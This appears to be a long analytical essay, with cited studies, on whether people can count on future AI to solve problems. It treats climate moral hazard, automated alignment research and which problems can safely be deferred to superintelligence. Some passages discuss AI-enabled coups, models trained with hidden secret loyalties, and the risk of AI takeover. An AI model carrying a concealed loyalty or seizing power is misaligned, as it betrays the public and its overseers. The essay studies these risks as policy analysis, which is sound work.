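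Poor use of AI can do harm quickly. In June 2025 ProPublica reported on an AI tool that a US government employee had written to pick out wasteful contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool read only the beginning of each contract and valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A better model would have made fewer mistakes, but someone who understood the contracts would still have needed to check the list.

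Old equipment is another obstacle. A British parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that about 28 per cent of central government's computer systems were out of date. Such systems can prevent an AI from reading the records they hold. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can do better when it hires specialists and gives them computers. It tested Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability in the month Anthropic announced the model. But the institute can only report what it finds and can't stop a release.

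Suppose a new regulation takes two years: six months of analysis and drafting, then eighteen months of consultation, votes and legal challenge. If AI made the analysis and drafting ten times faster, the whole process would still take almost nineteen months. Governments could also shorten the later stages, but some of that time is there to let people who would lose from a rule object to it. Removing that time would help law keep up with technology, but it would also make government less accountable.

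### Who controls the remedy

Weinberg hoped that a technological fix could spare society the work of persuading people to behave differently. That hope is weakest where people already understand a problem and some of them gain from it. American legislators, for example, use mapping software to draw electoral districts that favour their own party. Software can also expose the practice. In a Pennsylvania case, the political scientist Jowei Chen had a computer draw 500 maps without regard to party, and none gave Republicans the 13 of 18 seats they held under the actual map. The state's highest court threw out that map in 2018. The following year the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear such cases, so in many states the remedy is now up to the legislators who drew the districts.

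AI could make this kind of conflict much worse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize a country. Until now, coups have needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. In August 1991, commanders of elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader who could replace soldiers and officials with AI would no longer need their cooperation.

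Such a leader might openly deploy AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. A company executive, or a spy inside the company, might train a secret loyalty into a model that the army and civil service later adopt. A small group might also keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself for long enough to seize power with it. These are forecasts, and no one has carried out a coup of this kind. The risk applies to the remedies above, because a secret loyalty could be especially useful in an AI that advises ministers, inspects treaties and summarises public opinion. Whoever the AI secretly served would gain more power as institutions came to rely on it.

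Suppliers can also gain influence without a coup. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive models could decide a contest between rival campaigns that all use them, by choosing which positions the models will argue for. Equal access among customers would not prevent this. In May 2025, the Grok chatbot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. The change was clumsy enough for users to notice within hours, and a subtler one might have lasted much longer.

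Defenders of the remedy argument can reply that wide access would keep any one group from getting too far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Small charities and local activists could then afford advocacy that only rich organisations can buy now. But wide access also helps anyone who wants to make a pathogen or attack a hospital's computers. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. Courts, legislatures and auditors could then have AI as good as the executive's, without everyone having the most dangerous tools.

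Developers can also limit what AI will help anyone do. GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories show that such limits can restrain ordinary users. They restrain the developer much less, because it can retrain the model or use a version without them, as the researchers did with GPT-4o. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the limits to apply to a company's own leaders, and want outside auditors to search models for secret loyalties.

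A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company could hold a government to such limits. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department soon reached an agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic's supporters saw its refusal as a check on the abuse of power, while its opponents objected that a private company was overruling an elected government. That objection is also fair if the aim is to stop a few people from controlling AI. Limits set by a law passed in the open would be more legitimate than those in a supplier's contract and would bind every supplier, but the government that wants the limits removed may be able to block the law.

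## Does the prospect of a remedy make people less careful?

Opponents of a law to limit AI can argue that better AI will soon make the law unnecessary. If enough people believe them, the promise of a remedy may do harm before the remedy exists. This is a form of moral hazard, in which people take less care because they expect to escape the consequences.

The idea comes from insurance, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) explain in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*. Suppose a house has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fire that would do $200,000 of damage, and a sprinkler system costing $500 a year would halve that chance. The sprinklers would save an uninsured owner an average of $1,000 a year in damage, so they are worth buying. If an insurer pays 90 per cent of any damage, the owner saves only $100 and may not buy them. Many insurers therefore offer discounts for sprinklers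 or insist on smoke alarms.

Unlike insurance, a remedy for a public problem may involve no outside party who pays for the damage. Merk and Wagner suggest in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* that "risk compensation" may be a better name for the loss of caution, since people take more risks when they feel safer. The comparison with insurance works best when one group makes the decision and another suffers for it, as when today's voters leave a problem to their grandchildren.

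Warnings about moral hazard often combine three effects, which need different evidence:

| Effect | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Individuals take more risk | People chosen at random to hear about a remedy take less care than people who don't hear about it |
| Governments postpone action | A government counts on a future remedy and does less in the meantime than it would have done without it |
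| Interested parties use the remedy as cover | A company cites the remedy to resist limits on its business, but does little to make it work |

Researchers can run experiments to test the effect on individuals. The other two effects are harder to establish because nobody can rerun a country's history without the remedy. Climate policy has the longest record on all three.

### Hearing about geoengineering

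Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight away. In the version scientists discuss most, aircraft would spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, imitating the effect of a large volcanic eruption. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. Critics fear that people who hear about this option will see less reason to cut emissions.

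In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) tested whether learning about a possible remedy for climate change makes people do less to limit it. They gave 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 apiece. Everyone read about climate change, and one randomly chosen group also read about spraying aerosols into the stratosphere. That group bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 in the group that read only the basic text. Even people who thought the spraying would work did not buy significantly fewer.

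The difference between the averages could be due to chance. After adjusting for education, attitudes and other factors, Merk and colleagues estimated that reading about the spraying raised purchases by a statistically significant 0.77 offsets. But people reported some of those attitudes after reading the text. The text may have changed those attitudes, in which case adjusting for them could bias the estimate. The experiment is good evidence against a large fall in purchases and weaker evidence for a rise.

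Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hid the purpose of their experiment so that participants would not give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In March 2022, 2,284 Americans read short texts on several subjects. Some read one about solar geoengineering, while others read one about ordinary ways of cutting emissions or about racism instead. Roughly 15 per cent of each group then gave some of their earnings to a climate charity. They concluded that any effect on the chance of donating was smaller than 5 percentage points. The effect could still be moderate, because a fall of almost 5 points from 15 would mean losing almost a third of the donors.

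Other large experiments have also found little effect. In April 2024, researchers gave some of 2,509 surveyed Americans a balanced description of stratospheric spraying. It did not significantly change their support for policies to cut emissions, and it made them slightly less confident that technology could solve global warming without such cuts, the opposite of what critics fear. Merk and Wagner ran Facebook advertisements for an American environmental group, with about 340,000 observations. Mentioning geoengineering mostly made no difference to how many people "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. Both acts take little effort, though, and people can do them without caring much about emissions.

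The evidence on carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, is more mixed. In an online experiment with 984 American adults, reading about removal in general, or about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, made climate change seem less threatening, which weakened support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives. In some cases, the text also raised support in other ways. Reading about replanting forests did not have the same effect. Victoria Campbell-Arvai, Sol Hart, Kaitlin Raimi and Kimberly Wolske ran that experiment and later designed two more, which also varied whether people read about the damage from climate change. The results were again mixed, according to *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*, from CLOSUP, a policy centre at the University of Michigan.

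The effect seems to depend on how the technology is described. In 2019 Raimi and colleagues found that a very optimistic account of geoengineering, which suggested people would need to do little more about climate change, reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions. Most of the experiments that found no effect used balanced texts that mentioned the risks. A company selling the technology would have less reason to mention them. Reading a few paragraphs in a survey is also very different from living for years with a programme that appears to work.

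### Cuts that exist only on paper

The people who write national climate plans have often relied on computer models that calculate the cheapest way to limit warming. These models tend to favour removing carbon later over cutting emissions now, partly because they discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $200 in 50 years' time counts as only about $17 today, which makes it cheaper in the model than cutting a tonne now for $50.

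In 2015 the climate scientist Kevin Anderson found that 344 of the 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C assumed large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air. The usual method was to grow plants, burn them in power stations and bury the carbon dioxide. The following year, Anderson and Glen Peters argued in *Science* that relying on this was "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" rather than insurance. If the removal failed, the world would already have emitted the carbon, and poorer people would suffer most from the warming. They supported research into removal but wanted governments to plan as if it would not work at scale.

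Their warning about scale still looks sound. A 2024 assessment led by the University of Oxford found that newer methods, including those power stations and air-capture machines, removed about 1.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while many scenarios assume billions of tonnes. In *Beyond Emissions Trading to a Negative Carbon Economy*, Bednar (2025) describes how assuming carbon removal let each round of scenarios aim for lower temperatures even though emissions had kept rising since the previous round.

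Modellers can fairly reply that a scenario shows what would have to happen to meet a target and is not a plan. If the target is strict enough, the scenario will include carbon removal, because some emissions, such as those from livestock, are very hard to eliminate. Even Markusson and McLaren, who study the politics of carbon removal and worry about its effects, see little or no hope of reaching net zero without a significant amount of it.

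Duncan McLaren uses the term "mitigation deterrence" for the danger that the prospect of carbon removal will reduce or delay emission cuts. In a 2020 paper he described three ways this could happen. A government may count on removal in place of cuts and then not get it. Removal may cause new emissions, for instance if companies use captured carbon dioxide to force more oil out of the ground. People may also cut emissions less because they expect removal to make up the difference, even though nobody has planned to provide it.

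An example with invented figures shows how the first of these works. A country that can safely emit 100 units plans to remove 30, so it allows itself 130. If it removes only 10, its net emissions are 120, 20 per cent over the limit, even though it kept to its plan for cutting emissions. McLaren estimated that the three effects together could add up to 1.4°C of warming. Markusson and von Rothkirch (2026) cite a range of 0.3 to 1.5°C above the 1.5°C limit. These warming estimates describe what could happen under assumptions about how much removal would replace cuts, and are not measurements of delay.

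*Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, reviews case studies of how delay happens in several European countries and industries. Danish climate policy gives a surprisingly large role to biochar, a kind of charcoal that farmers can bury to store carbon, and this helps the country's intensive livestock farming to continue. Petrochemical companies describe a future in which carbon from the air replaces oil as their raw material, so they don't have to plan for making less plastic. In forestry, more accurate measurement has allowed landowners to sell more carbon credits without storing any more carbon.

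Markusson and colleagues do not claim that everyone who promotes a remedy wants to delay emissions cuts. Researchers, farmers and officials may each promote one sincerely and still, together, make cuts easier to postpone. It is therefore hard to prove from a company's statements alone that it is using a remedy as an excuse for delay. More useful evidence would be whether the company pays to develop the remedy and accepts binding limits in case it fails.

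The case studies also do not show how much governments would have cut emissions otherwise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* offers Britain as a counterexample. British leaders received an extensive briefing on solar geoengineering in 2009, and few governments have been better informed since. Ten years later, Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal target. This is fair evidence that knowing about a remedy need not stop a government from acting, but one country's example cannot rule out the effect elsewhere. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* points out that solar geoengineering's effect on emissions would be hard to determine even afterwards.

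*Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the disagreement to what researchers choose to study. Those who study individuals tend to define moral hazard narrowly and leave out the economic and political interests that shape policy. Findings about individuals are compatible with findings about those interests. A voter who reads about air-capture machines may want emissions cut as much as before, while an oil company uses the same machines to argue against cuts.

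A practical response is to set separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that a country cannot use promised removal to excuse a failure to cut emissions. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, say that such policies could help prevent deterrence while still supporting the growth of removal. In the invented example above, the country would have to limit its emissions to 100 whether or not it removed any carbon.

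### AI's own electricity

The same argument now arises over AI's own emissions. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI companies, told a conference in Washington in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, so he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it."

AI runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that also store files and stream films. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total. It expected this to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI as the main cause. Its projections for 2035 ranged from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, because nobody knows how popular or efficient AI will become.

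Google reported in August 2025 that the energy its Gemini assistant used for a typical text request had fallen 33-fold in a year. But if people made 50 times as many requests, total energy use would still rise by about half (50 ÷ 33 ≈ 1.5). Google's data centres used 27 per cent more electricity in 2024, but the company bought enough clean power to cut the emissions it attributes to that electricity by 12 per cent. This shows that growth in AI need not always raise emissions, although Google's total emissions still rose.

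The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated in 2025 how much AI could save in three areas by 2035. They expected it to help electricity grids use more wind and solar power, help developers make better-tasting substitutes for meat and dairy, and reduce emissions from cars. The IEA made its own estimate of what existing uses of AI could save if they became widespread. The table sets these beside AI's costs and beside savings that one company has claimed so far:

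| | Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or equivalent per year |
|---|---|
| Emissions from data centres' electricity, 2024 (IEA) | 0.18 |
| The same in 2035 (IEA projections) | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Emissions from AI and data centres in 2035 (Stern and colleagues) | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Potential savings in 2035 (IEA) | about 1.4 |
| Potential savings in 2035 (Stern and colleagues) | 3.2 to 5.4 |
| Savings that Google credited to five of its products in 2024 | 0.026 |

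The potential savings, if real, are considerably larger than AI's own emissions, so Schmidt's bet is not absurd. But nearly all of the range in Stern and colleagues' estimate comes from food, where the saving runs from 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes, depending largely on how many people switch to the substitutes. AI may improve the taste of a meat-free burger, but people still have to buy it. The IEA also warned that nothing then under way would ensure that businesses adopted the uses of AI included in its estimate.

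Observed savings are much smaller. In 2016 Google's DeepMind said that its AI had reduced the energy needed to cool a data centre by up to 40 per cent, a saving that engineers could check on a meter. The company's figure of 0.026 billion tonnes is less certain. It covers products such as thermostats and a map feature that suggests fuel-efficient routes, and Google had to estimate how much energy people would have used without them. Not all of this saving is due to AI, and even if the figure is correct, it is less than 1 per cent of the lowest saving that Stern and colleagues think possible.

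Schmidt also treats the climate goals as something the world either meets or misses. But warming does more damage with every fraction of a degree, so emissions cuts are still worth making after a target is out of reach. Limiting AI's emissions also need not mean giving up its benefits. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, announced in 2023, can produce a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on a single specialised processor, and forecasts help grid operators plan for wind and sunshine. Requiring new data centres to pay for clean power would hardly affect a tool like that.

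### Complacency and cover in AI safety

AI companies that plan to use AI for alignment research resemble a government that plans to remove carbon later. Their plans may look adequate because they count on help that does not yet fully exist. Carlsmith, who supports using AI in this way, lists two dangers that correspond to the effects seen in climate policy. The idea of passing the problem to AI could make people complacent by hiding how much work they will still have to do, and it could help developers justify building dangerous systems.

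The geoengineering experiments are a poor guide to either danger. They tested members of the public, who had little to gain from neglecting emissions, whereas an AI company can earn a lot by releasing a more capable model sooner. Its employees also know far more about the proposed remedy than a survey respondent knows about stratospheric spraying. That knowledge could make them better at judging the remedy's weaknesses, but they could also be more inclined to believe in it because their careers depend on it.

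A company's spending on the remedy is more informative. When OpenAI set up its team to build an automated alignment researcher in July 2023, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that much and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. When Jan Leike left the team, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI may have made the promise in good faith, and competition for computing power may have been enough to keep it from being fulfilled, much as sincere support for biochar can delay cuts to farm emissions. People outside the company could still point to the promise as a reason not to worry.

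Carlsmith also worries that work on using AI for safety will draw attention and money away from capability restraint. Developers may expect to save their willingness to slow down for when AI can help most. But he points out that slowing down early may not use up that willingness. Countries and companies that do so could learn how to coordinate and build ways to check on one another, which would make it easier to slow down later. A developer who relies on stopping at the last moment misses that practice.

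Handing work to AI can also make people worse at checking that work, even when the AI behaves as intended. Some early evidence comes from a 2025 study of four Polish centres, in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. The doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancerous in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in workload or in the patients may explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose some skill or attention, alignment researchers who leave most of their work to AI could also become worse at noticing its mistakes.

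### The cost of refusing a remedy

A useful remedy can still be worth developing if it makes people less careful, because they may be much safer overall. Drugs that prevent HIV infection are a clear example. As more gay men in Sydney and Melbourne began taking them, the share who always used condoms with casual partners fell from 46 per cent in 2013 to 31 per cent in 2017. Yet in New South Wales, new HIV diagnoses among gay and bisexual men fell by about a quarter in the year after a large programme began supplying the drugs in 2016. Less condom use does some harm, because the drugs don't prevent other infections, but withholding them to keep people careful would have left more men with HIV.

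Whether a remedy is worth some carelessness depends on how well it works, how much less careful people become and how likely it is to fail. Suppose a remedy halves the harm from a danger, but people who rely on it become careless enough to raise the harm by 20 per cent without it. If the remedy works, the harm is 0.5 × 1.2, or 60 per cent of the original level. If it fails, the harm is 120 per cent. Relying on the remedy reduces the expected harm if its chance of working is above one in three. If carelessness instead raises the harm by 80 per cent, the chance has to be above 89 per cent. The HIV drugs had passed clinical trials before health services supplied them widely, whereas large-scale carbon removal and automated alignment research have not had a comparable test. Expected harm is also a poor guide if the harm from failure would be permanent.

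A visible remedy can even make people take a problem more seriously. In the German offsets experiment, 42 per cent of those who read about stratospheric spraying said it had made them more alarmed about climate change, and 3 per cent said it had made them less alarmed. People may reason that experts would not consider something so drastic without good cause. A remedy that people like can also remove a motive for denying the problem. In an experiment Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay reported in 2014, 22 per cent of Republicans accepted a scientific forecast of warming when the proposed solution was government regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it was free-market technology.

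Carlsmith argues against refusing to use AI in AI safety work, because alignment research done without it would fall further behind. He thinks it would be extremely foolish on present evidence to give up "the most powerful tool in the toolbox", though he also calls it the most dangerous one. His argument is strong against rejecting AI's help while companies keep building more capable systems. But it gives those companies no reason to relax their other precautions, just as the need for some carbon removal gives an oil company no reason to emit more.

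## Which problems can be left for more capable AI to solve?

Carlsmith wants people to use AI to help with alignment while they keep taking other precautions. Some people who expect superintelligence go further and would put nearly all of today's effort into alignment. They would leave other problems, including the others that AI causes, for an aligned superintelligence to deal with. People in the field often call this deferral "punting".

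MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents the case for leaving every problem except alignment to superintelligence, then rejects much of it. The argument is that if people build a superintelligence and fail to align it, it will take control, and nothing they prepared on other subjects will matter. If they succeed, they can ask it to solve the remaining problems, and it will solve them much better than they could have. In both cases, work done today on anything except alignment makes no difference. The second case assumes the last two premises of the remedy argument, that the remedy comes in time and that those able to use it do so.

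MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for more capable AI, and give the search for new drugs as an example. If AI will soon search far faster than people can, searching harder by hand helps only until the AI arrives. Suppose a team would need eight years to find a good drug by hand, and an AI that can do it in six months will arrive in three years. The AI would finish first, so the team's work wouldn't get patients a drug any sooner. If the AI takes 15 years to arrive, the team finds the drug seven and a half years before the AI would have.

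Waiting does little harm in the three-year case because the problem stays the same. A molecule that would work today will still work in three years, and whoever owns the AI will want to sell the drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, because they expect it to come late in an intelligence explosion. They do want a few people to become experts in it now.

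### When waiting fails

A problem cannot be left for more capable AI to solve if the harm will be done before that AI arrives. For example, AI may be able to disrupt public debate before it can advise governments on how to respond. A seizure of power is a more serious example. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will be able to take over a country with AI's help before AI could do so by itself, because those people would already have some power. A superintelligence that arrived afterwards could not restore the old balance of power, since the people who had taken over would control it.

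Early decisions affect some problems that arise much later. Governments are now forming norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how many armed drones they later build. The main treaty on outer space dates from 1967 and has hardly changed since. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027, and if those last as long as the 1967 treaty has, they will still apply when AI makes large-scale settlement possible.

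More intelligence may not make institutions much faster, either. A treaty can take years to negotiate. Presidents and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so whoever is in charge shortly before superintelligence arrives will probably still be in charge when it does. AI researchers could lose their influence even sooner. Today they could collectively refuse to work for any company that crossed an agreed line, but that threat will mean little once AI can do their jobs.

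### A bargain to make before anyone wins

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a "veil of ignorance", a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. The United States and China, for example, could agree that whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

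A country with a 20 per cent chance of winning all the world's power and resources would be better off with a guaranteed 20 per cent of them, even though the average is the same. A fifth of an enormously richer world would already pay for security, health and comfort, and the other four-fifths would add much less. For the same reason, a stronger rival with an 80 per cent chance would rather have 80 per cent for certain.

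To put invented numbers on this, suppose each country values a share at its square root, so that everything is worth √100, or 10, and nothing is worth 0:

| | Weaker rival | Stronger rival |
|---|---|---|
| Value of racing for everything | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Value of a guaranteed share | √20 ≈ 4.5 | √80 ≈ 8.9 |
| Value of everything, once it has won | 10 | 10 |

Before the race, both countries gain from the agreement. Afterwards, the winner would have to trade something worth 10 for something worth 4.5 or 8.9, and it no longer faces any risk that would make the trade worthwhile. The agreement therefore has to bind both countries before the race.

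Overconfidence could prevent this bargain, as it could in a dispute over territory. If the value of a share is proportional to its square root, a country that believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning everything will demand at least 64 per cent, because √0.64 is 0.8. No deal is possible if both countries are that confident. If each puts its chance at 70 per cent, each will accept 49 per cent and a deal is just possible. The bargain also depends on what the rivals want. A government that wants prosperity may be content with a fifth of a vast economy, but one that wants to dominate its rival gets little from a fifth of the power.

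MacAskill and Moorhouse admit such promises would be very hard to make credible, and suggest that AI could help. That help may come too late, because an AI that can make a superpower keep its promises may exist only when both sides can already see who is ahead. The bargain should be easier within a single country. Nearly every American today might agree that no small group should take complete control of the government, and courts and elections already exist to enforce that. But once it becomes clear who stands to gain, those people will resist new restrictions.

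### Preparing the help

People can also influence how soon AI can help with a problem and whether governments use that help. Collecting good data on a problem may let developers train an AI to work on it months earlier, which could matter a great deal if everything else is moving fast. Officials who handle secret material often cannot use the best models, so a government that wants AI advice in a crisis has to arrange secure access beforehand. Its leaders also have to be willing to listen. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians could already get better advice from impartial experts, but often choose advisers for their loyalty.

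Developers have to decide how such an adviser should behave. A model might have instructions both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders. If an order seems unconstitutional, how sure must the model be before it refuses? Someone who plans to leave every other problem to AI still has to answer questions like this first, because the answers affect how the AI will handle those problems.

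Companies may also have more profitable uses for their AI than safety work. According to the introduction to a 2026 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, the companies plan to redirect AI labour to safety when the time comes, but none has committed to a particular share of it. A plan to leave a problem for later is weak if nobody has promised to work on it then.

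### Collingridge's dilemma

These exceptions are modern cases of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn what a technology will do only once it is hard to change. David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

Leaving a problem for more capable AI addresses the lack of knowledge. A superintelligence would presumably know far more than anyone does today about how to govern settlements in space. But existing arrangements become more entrenched the longer people wait, and good advice is of little use once a decision can't be reversed.

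Collingridge's answer was to keep mistakes easy to correct. He wanted people to introduce technologies in small steps, prefer flexible designs and spread decisions among many people, so that they could learn from errors before too much depended on a technology. In an intelligence explosion there may be little time to learn this way, because human decisions would not speed up as much as the technology. His advice still helps to distinguish deliberately keeping a question open from ignoring it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, which would leave open the question of who may settle other stars. If governments ignore the question, the first country able to launch the probes may decide it for everyone.

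### Too little deferral, or too much?

In the online discussion after the paper's announcement in March 2025, one critic objected that nobody has shown a superintelligence can be aligned at all. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90 per cent and thought this risk outweighed every other problem in the paper. He wanted a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence.

Moorhouse replied that a danger that threatens everything doesn't necessarily deserve all the effort. A car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the other preparations, but the couple shouldn't spend nearly the whole wedding budget on car safety. The critic answered that crashes are rare, and that a better comparison would be a wedding where the bride or groom is about to leave for Mars and half the engineers among the guests expect the mission to be fatal.

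Moorhouse also calculated how estimates of takeover risk should affect priorities. Someone who puts the risk at 60 per cent should think work against takeover 60 times as important as someone who puts it at 1 per cent does, if the work is equally likely to succeed. Other work matters only if there is no takeover, which the two people consider 40 and 99 per cent likely. The more worried person should therefore value other work about 0.4 times as much as the other person does (40 ÷ 99), which is still a good deal. If the risk is 90 per cent, as the critic estimated, the figure falls to about 0.1. The critic said that a moratorium would make the other work redundant, but he also accepted that these problems would become relevant if it ended. They would therefore still deserve attention during a moratorium, which would give people time to prepare for them.

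Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, has since published an argument for deferring more questions, at least in research on long-term strategy. *Which questions can't we punt* guesses that the world's capacity for this research will be 100 times greater in about five years, though the increase could take from one and a half to 15 years. Work done today on a question that matters only after that increase could lose nearly all its value. The post therefore recommends that researchers postpone questions about later periods unless they have a reason to study them now. It still recommends looking for quick first answers, in case the researchers are wrong about the timing.

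A reader replied that uncertainty about AI's help weakens this advice. Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of doing 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and otherwise adds nothing. Work done today then keeps about half its value (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5). If the chance is 90 per cent, it keeps about a tenth. Some projects are many times more valuable than others, so a very good one may still be better than the alternatives after losing half its value.

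The reader also worked out how a whole field should divide its effort, assuming that the value of an extra researcher falls in inverse proportion to the number already working on a problem. If a problem that AI will never help with deserves 100 researchers, an equally important one with a 50 per cent chance of AI help deserves 50, and one with a 90 per cent chance deserves ten, which is still enough to do much more than look for a quick first answer.

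Forethought's side accepted the mathematics but thought the chance of help could easily exceed 90 per cent for some questions. People living before the Industrial Revolution, for example, could reasonably have predicted that humanity would get much better at planning for space before anyone reached the Moon. The reader thought such confidence was rarely justified, because outsiders might not have access to the best AI, and because AI might become good at engineering before it became good at philosophy. The experiments with research agents in 2026 support the second doubt, since the agents did the engineering well but made poor choices about what to pursue.

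Michael Dickens develops that doubt in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*. He agrees that ten years of ordinary human research will not settle questions such as how to treat AI systems, because philosophers have made little progress on comparable questions in 300 years. But he expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so an intelligence explosion could begin before AI has answered them. A reader objected that an aligned superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are, which may be true but does not address whether the answers would come before the explosion begins. Dickens adds that a good answer may change nothing, since factory farming continues even though, he says, nearly all moral philosophers think it is wrong. On balance he would rather pause frontier AI, though he doubts this is achievable.

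### A test for four problems

The exceptions and objections suggest three questions to ask before leaving a problem for later:

1. Will capable AI arrive before the harm does?
2. Will people still have the same choices when it arrives?
3. Will it be good at this kind of problem, and will those who control it want to use it that way?

A problem can wait if the answer to all three questions is yes. If any answer is no, people need to do something now, but it may be much less than solving the whole problem.

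A long search for a new drug by hand can be left for more capable AI if that AI will arrive soon after the search would begin. Drug discovery as a whole cannot wait, because people are already ill and new drugs will still have to go through human trials. Hospitals can collect tissue samples and set up trials now, and that work will become more valuable when AI produces more drugs to test.

Similarly, only some rules for space settlement can wait. Deciding how to share out distant galaxies can, as *Which questions can't we punt* recommends, because nobody can reach them yet and later advisers should know much more. Rights in nearby space fail the second question. The 1967 treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space but does not clearly say who owns what a company mines there, and since 2015 American law has let companies keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect decisions about asteroid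 mining to set precedents for larger claims. They suggest rules that would take effect only later, for instance once the space economy is 1 per cent the size of the Earth's.

Countries may already be starting to see who will lead in space, which would weaken the veil of ignorance. According to notes to a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The podcast discusses whether the country could use that lead to keep its rivals out. A government that expects to be far ahead has less reason to accept limits than one that is unsure of its position.

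All three questions count against leaving seizures of power to more capable AI. A seizure could happen before superintelligence exists, it would remove choices people have now, and those who took power would not use AI to undo it. *Which questions can't we punt* argues that there is little reason to work directly on coups that would need much stronger AI, apart from building coalitions against them and studying how precedents might affect them. That seems right for technical defences, which depend on the details of systems nobody has built. It is less convincing for laws about whom military AI must obey, because these will be easiest to pass while nobody knows whose power they would limit.

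The treatment of digital minds, meaning AI systems whose experiences or interests might matter morally, is the hardest of the four problems. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and it is unclear what would count as death for a mind that someone can copy, switch off and restore. Even a simple rule, such as giving every copy of an AI a vote, can go badly wrong, because the systems that copied themselves fastest would win elections. These seem like questions on which more capable AI could give wiser advice.

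But companies may create such minds in vast numbers before anyone has an answer, and they will have a financial interest in the answer. Customers who want companions will pay for AI that seems to have feelings, while owners who want cheap labour will prefer AI that denies having any. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which people have bred for fast growth and which have no say in this. Wrongly giving AI systems property and political rights could also be dangerous, since those rights would make it easier for them to take power from people.

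*Which questions can't we punt* would leave much of the detail until later, including how companies should respond when an AI reports on its own condition. It assumes, however, that large numbers of morally significant digital minds will not arrive very soon. One commenter thought the best reason to work on the subject now was to keep bad norms from becoming fixed. Inexpensive, reversible steps fit both views. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to preserve its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so people can restore a model if they later decide that deleting it would have been wrong.

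### How the speed of AI changes the answer

If capable AI comes soon, a long search for a drug by hand is pointless, because the AI shortens the search. A treaty becomes more urgent, because the AI does little to shorten the negotiations. If capable AI comes slowly, the search is worth doing, and governments have time to learn from experience before they settle the rules. A gradual rise in ability would also let weaker AI help people prepare for stronger AI.

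Some philosophers doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper on the subject, David Thorstad finds that many of Bostrom's examples plausibly describe how AI might improve very fast but give no evidence that it will. AI has advanced quickly since Bostrom wrote, but human researchers directed that progress, so it does not prove that AI will dramatically speed up its own development.

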